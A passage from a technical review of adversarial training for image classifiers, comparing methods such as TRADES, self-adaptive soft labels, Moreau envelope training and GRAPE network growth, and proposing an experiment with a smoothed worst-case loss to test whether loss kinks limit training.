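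| One-step training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0% |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 0.0% |
| Mixed loss | 2.6% |
| Self-adaptive soft labels | 29.3% |
| Mixed loss and self-adaptive soft labels | 30.3% |
| Random noise and self-adaptive soft labels | 43.8% |
| TRADES, attack maximises cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| TRADES, attack maximises the change in predictions | 55.4% |
| Full method | 63.0% |

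The full method combines the first version of TRADES with self-adaptive labels and random noise on the training images. It comes within 2.5 points of 20-step training with the same additions and takes less than a sixth of the time.

The table gives much less support to the theory. The mixed loss is the technique that should reduce jumps in the gradient, but training with it alone still led to catastrophic overfitting, and adding it to self-adaptive labels raised accuracy by only one point. Ordinary label smoothing also satisfies Theorem 4.1 but had no effect. Self-adaptive training must help through something other than the softness of its labels, perhaps by giving less weight to images that are hard for the network to classify. Random noise loosens the smoothness bound, because it lets the perturbations lie further apart, yet it raised accuracy from 29.3% to 43.8%.

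Zhong and colleagues measured Hessian eigenvalues over the parameters, which makes this the most informative of these studies. TRADES lowered the ten largest eigenvalues considerably. Self-adaptive labels barely changed them but made the loss surface look smoother in plots and raised accuracy by 29 points. The two versions of TRADES had almost the same top eigenvalues, so these don't explain the difference between their robust accuracies of 31.0% and 55.4%.

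The quality of the attack is a more likely explanation for the improvement than smoothness. The two versions differ only in how they choose perturbations for training, and Zhong and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting mainly to one-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels. A 20-step attack that stops at the first misclassification raised the baseline from 0.0% to 36.2% without soft labels or a mixed loss. Random noise may also help by changing pixels that the one-step attack would miss.

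The architecture also matters a lot. Replacing the PreActResNet-18 with a ConvNeXt of similar size raised the first version of TRADES from 31.0% to 71.0%, more than the full method achieved on the original network.

### Training on the Moreau envelope

For a weakly convex loss and a small enough parameter r, the Moreau envelope smooths out the kinks but keeps the same minima and stationary points. Unlike a mixed loss, it therefore doesn't change the task.

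In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024), Xiao and colleagues used this idea to address the instability that kinks cause in their earlier theory of generalisation. Their method, Moreau Envelope-A, alternates between an inner minimisation, which looks for the point θ̂ that defines the envelope at θ, and an outer one, which moves θ towards θ̂. They proved a stability guarantee for weakly convex losses with kinks and reported that the method reduced robust overfitting in experiments.

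The outer step has another effect. Since the envelope's gradient is (θ − θ̂)/r, a gradient step of size η gives

θ ← (1 − η/r) θ + (η/r) θ̂.

If η/r is 0.1, the new parameters are 90% of the old ones plus 10% of the latest inner solution. This is a moving average of the weights, which could reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to kinks. Singla and colleagues mention earlier work that mitigated robust overfitting with weight averaging and knowledge distillation, which trains a network on another network's predictions. Crediting smoothness would require comparing the method with an ordinary run whose weights are averaged at the same rate. The theory also requires weak convexity, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

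### Growing the network during training

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the network larger as it trains. It starts with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width. Each growth step widens one block by about 15%, so a block needs ten steps to reach its usual width. The output weights of the new channels start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's predictions.

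GRAPE chooses which block to widen by estimating how many dimensions each block's outputs use on attacked images and dividing that number by the block's current width. It also adds a stabilising term to the loss, which is based on adversarial weight perturbation and is stronger for vulnerable images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy |
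|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.70% |
| Growth only | 53.28% |
| Stabilisation only | 56.05% |
| Stabilisation, growth in a fixed order | 56.52% |
| GRAPE: stabilisation, growth guided by the score | 56.94% |

Most of the gain comes from the stabilising term. Growing a network in a fixed order into a standard ResNet-18 beats ordinary training by 4.8 points, and Ye and colleagues argue from this that the order in which parameters become available matters. But the grown network also has the stabilising term, and it beats a fixed network with the same term by only 0.47 points. The sampling error on 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points, so confirming a difference this small would take repeated runs.

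GRAPE's network has 21% fewer parameters than the baseline and uses almost the same amount of computation. Ye and colleagues did not measure curvature or test stronger attacks, and their results don't show whether a smoother loss contributed.

### An experiment that would isolate smoothness

A decisive test would vary the kinks in the loss while keeping the network, the task and the attack almost the same. The attacker could choose from a fixed list of K perturbations for each image, perhaps collected from attacks on several trained networks. Training could then find the worst one exactly by trying them all. The network should use smooth units, so that every kink comes from the attack switching between perturbations.

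If ℓₖ is the loss on an image under perturbation k, the ordinary worst-case loss is the largest ℓₖ. A smooth version is

φ_β = (1/β) log [ (1/K) Σₖ exp(β ℓₖ) ].

The gradient of the smooth loss φ_β is a weighted average of the gradients for the K perturbations, with weights proportional to exp(βℓₖ). When the worst perturbation changes, the weights shift gradually, so the gradient doesn't jump. The smooth loss is never above the true maximum and is below it by at most (log K)/β, or about 0.04 for K = 50 and β = 100. For two perturbations with losses θ and −θ, the true maximum is |θ|, while φ_β has slope tanh(βθ) and still has its minimum at zero.

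The constant β controls the smoothness. Where two perturbations with gradients g₁ and g₂ tie, φ_β has extra curvature of (β/4)‖g₁ − g₂‖² along the direction g₁ − g₂. Halving β halves this curvature and doubles the largest possible error in the loss. One would train with several values of β and with the exact maximum, from the same initial weights and at many learning rates, and use finite differences to confirm that the loss had become smoother. The main outcome should be the number of steps each run needs to reach a given exact worst-case loss on the training images, so that no run benefits from being tested against a softer attack. One would measure test robustness separately.

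If kinks slow training, moderate smoothing should allow larger stable steps or reach a given loss sooner. If runs with and without smoothing progress alike even though their measured smoothness differs, kinks do not limit training in this setting. The experiment should also vary batch size, because averaging over many images blends their small kinks into something close to ordinary curvature. Smoothing each image's loss might therefore help with small batches but make no difference with full ones.
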